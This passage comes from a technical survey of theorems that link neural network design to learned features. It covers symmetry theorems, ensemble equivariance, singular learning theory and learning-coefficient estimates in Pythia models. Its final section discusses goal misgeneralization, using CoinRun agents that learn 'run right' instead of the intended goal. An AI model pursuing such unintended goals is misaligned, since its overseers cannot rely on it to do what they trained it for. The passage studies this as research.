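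The main theorem also doesn't fully describe real training, because it covers the limit of unlimited training time under a simplified loss that is accurate only for small scores. He and colleagues prove that the simplified and true losses lead to similar paths over any fixed period if the scale is small enough, but their bound on the difference grows exponentially with time. And because the network is trained on the full table, the theorem can't predict how it would fill in missing entries. He and colleagues leave that question open, along with grokking.

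### Why an average can be symmetric when its members are not

Other theorems concern data augmentation. For example, suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on one image, (1, 1), with target 1. Swapping the pixels leaves this image unchanged, so the data are symmetric. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount until they add up to 1. Weights that start at (0.9, 0.3) end at (0.8, 0.2), and weights that start at (0.3, 0.9) end at (0.2, 0.8). The two networks output 0.8 and 0.2 on the image (1, 0), and 0.2 and 0.8 on (0, 1). Neither network is invariant to the swap, but their average output is 0.5 on both images.

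If a weight setting and its transformed counterpart are equally likely at initialization, symmetric training keeps them counterparts as they train. The networks' average output over all possible initial weights is therefore equivariant throughout training, even on inputs unlike the training data. Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved this for infinitely wide networks in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, using the neural tangent kernel, a formula that describes how such networks train.

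In one experiment, networks were trained to predict the energy of a grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid is rotated by a quarter turn. On inputs far from the training data, the predictions of single networks varied under rotation by 82% of a typical energy, while the average predictions of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8%.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes the assumption of infinite width and covers stochastic gradient descent with random augmentation. The main requirement for the architecture is that transforming permitted weights always gives permitted weights. Convolutional filters meet this condition for quarter turns only if their outline looks the same after the turn. The theorem still requires averaging over infinitely many initializations. Averages over 1,000 networks were close to invariant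 but not exactly so, and even ensembles whose filters failed the condition came surprisingly close.

*Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) proves that, at infinite width, ordinary networks trained with data augmentation have the same average prediction as suitable group-convolutional networks, which have symmetry built into their architecture.

But engineers often use a single network, and under these theorems that network can be far from symmetric. Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, show that augmentation combined with regularisation can make the trained model itself equivariant. The two-weight network suggests why, since fitting the data doesn't change the difference w₁ − w₂ and weight decay gradually shrinks it to zero.

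The ensemble theorems also hold before training, since the average of infinitely many untrained networks is already equivariant. They describe a symmetry of the training set-up, which the average keeps throughout training, and don't identify any feature that a network has learned.

### Free energy and the learning coefficient

*Singular learning theory*, developed mainly by Sumio Watanabe, covers far more models and tasks than the theorems about groups. But it describes a solution by a number, the *learning coefficient* λ, instead of a list of features. λ measures how tightly the data constrain the weights around a solution.

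Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε approaches 0, and the exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient. If the loss is u² + v², these settings fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of the loss (u + v)², which stays the same when u rises and v falls by the same amount. The settings then fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. A network with d weights has λ = d/2 if the data constrain all of them, and less if some directions are free.

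The theory's main result is about a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all weight settings according to how well they fit n training examples. The probability of the region around a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where the *free energy* is

F ≈ nL + λ log n

and L is the solution's average training loss. Suppose solution A has L = 0.11 and λ = 10, while solution B has L = 0.10 and λ = 40. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 179 and 376, so the learner strongly favours A. With 100,000 examples they are about 11,115 and 10,461, and it favours B. When two solutions have the same loss, the one with the smaller λ eventually wins.

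λ can depend on the data and on the particular solution, both of which an architecture theorem leaves out. The architecture determines how the weights produce a function, and the data determine which changes to that function raise the loss. Solutions for the same architecture and data can also have different values of λ.

Researchers have used these ideas to study which of several possible solutions a network learns. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact learning coefficients for small networks with squared activations and describes grokking as selection between solutions with different free energies. *Patterning* (2026) instead reweights the training data to favour one of two algorithms for checking whether brackets balance.

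For larger networks, researchers have to estimate λ. They sample weights near the trained ones, favouring samples with low loss, and measure how much the loss rises on average. The formula in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained weights),

where β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. A related measurement, the *susceptibility*, tracks how a part of the network responds to small changes in the data. In a small language model, *Structural Inference* (2025) found that the strongest pattern in these responses was associated with dividing text into words. The measurements also separated the attention heads of the induction circuit, which continues sequences that have occurred before, from the other heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) followed susceptibilities through training and found a previously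 unknown structure related to counting spaces. In Pythia-14M, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found clusters for sentence openings, mathematics and code-like syntax.

Showing that such measurements track circuits is harder in bigger models. Ji and colleagues used interventions to identify a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They then measured the loss around the weights of all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks at 154 points in training. When the loss around a component became steeper, the component's causal effect also tended to grow, with a median correlation of 0.51. But most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of constrained directions was more specific to individual components, but it didn't follow the growth of circuit components that had already formed.

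They also found a problem with the usual way of estimating λ in models of this size. Sampling with standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. Settings strict enough to prevent this produced estimates that reflected only the sampling assumptions. Estimates for large models therefore need a check that the sampled networks still behave like the original.

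Engineers don't train networks by Bayesian sampling. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the link between the free-energy formula and the stages seen in gradient training conjectural. Pakman and colleagues' comparison of gradient descent with random weight settings also suggests that the volume of good solutions can't explain everything an optimiser does.

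### What a bridging theorem has to do

A theorem that connects a network's design to its learned structure should meet five demands:

- It takes the whole training set-up as input. The random seed can decide whether a network learns a task at all, as it did on the group A₅, so a theorem that ignores the starting weights could at best give probabilities.
- Its conclusion is false for random weights. Otherwise it describes the design and not what the network learned.
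- It determines the answer up to a stated equivalence. Reordering the neurons of a layer doesn't change the function, so no theorem could predict that the seventh neuron will detect wheels.
- It bounds the total error when approximate descriptions of several parts are put together.
- It predicts something that researchers can measure and might find to be false.

The table scores the existing results.

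| Result | Whole set-up | False for random weights | Determines the answer | Bounds combined errors | Measurable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues | No optimiser or starting weights | Yes | Partly, leaving phases and the number of neurons per frequency open | No | Yes |
| Marchetti and colleagues | No, assumes invariance | Yes | Up to a linear transformation | No | Yes |
| He and colleagues | Nearly, with a simplified loss | Yes | One representation per neuron, but which one depends on the start | No | Yes |
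| Ensemble theorems | Yes | No | Only the symmetry of the average | No | Yes |
| Singular learning theory | No optimiser | Partly, since λ depends on the weights | No, many algorithms can share one λ | No | Through estimates |

The work of He and colleagues comes closest to predicting learned structure. For commutative groups, they also show that where the outcome depends on chance, every frequency is equally likely to dominate.

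None of the results meets the fourth demand, and the theorems that identify particular features cover only a single layer of features. Suppose each layer of a deep network departs from its predicted behaviour by at most δ and magnifies differences in its input by at most a factor of K. After n layers, the error can reach δ(1 + K + … + Kⁿ⁻¹). With δ = 0.001 and 32 layers, this is 0.032 if K = 1 but about 4.3 million if K = 2. A useful theorem would have to prove that trained layers reduce each other's errors, or at least don't magnify them much. It would also have to treat the layers as learning together, because what one layer learns depends on the others. Rischel and Weichwald's work on combining approximate abstractions might help with the error bound, but it starts from abstractions that are already known.

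### Language models and goals

A theorem for language models would need to cover attention, many layers and optimisers such as Adam. Marchetti and colleagues leave open whether attention fits their framework. The data is an even bigger obstacle. The group theorems can predict features because the composition table determines the representations, and nobody knows what the equivalent of that table would be for ordinary text.

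The belief-state experiments suggest an intermediate step, because the hidden states that generate their sequences are known. It could be possible to prove that a transformer with random initial weights, trained with a given optimiser on sequences from such a known source, reaches the belief-state geometry within a stated error. Extending the theorem to text would still require an account of the hidden states that generate text, or a proof that doesn't need one.

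It is hard to state even what a theorem about learned goals would conclude. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks for precise mathematical definitions of an agent's goals and beliefs, and asks how much its behaviour can reveal about them. In CoinRun, "run right" and "go to the end wall" call for different behaviour only if the agent can pass through the wall. A theorem about goals must therefore specify the situations in which two goals have to agree to count as the same.

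The conservation law for the two-weight agent in the corridor is a small theorem of this kind. It predicts what the agent does when the coin is on the left from the data and the starting weights, and it is easy to test. A similar prediction for a CoinRun network would require knowing which features its convolutions form and how reward connects them to actions. The agent's choices also determine which situations it learns from, so the data change along with the weights.

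The minimax-regret theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoids these difficulties by assuming that training finds a policy close to the best one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* instead extends singular learning theory to regret, which could help explain when a learner switches from a simple policy to a more complicated one with less regret. But two policies can have the same regret and the same λ on the training levels and still pursue different goals once the coin moves.
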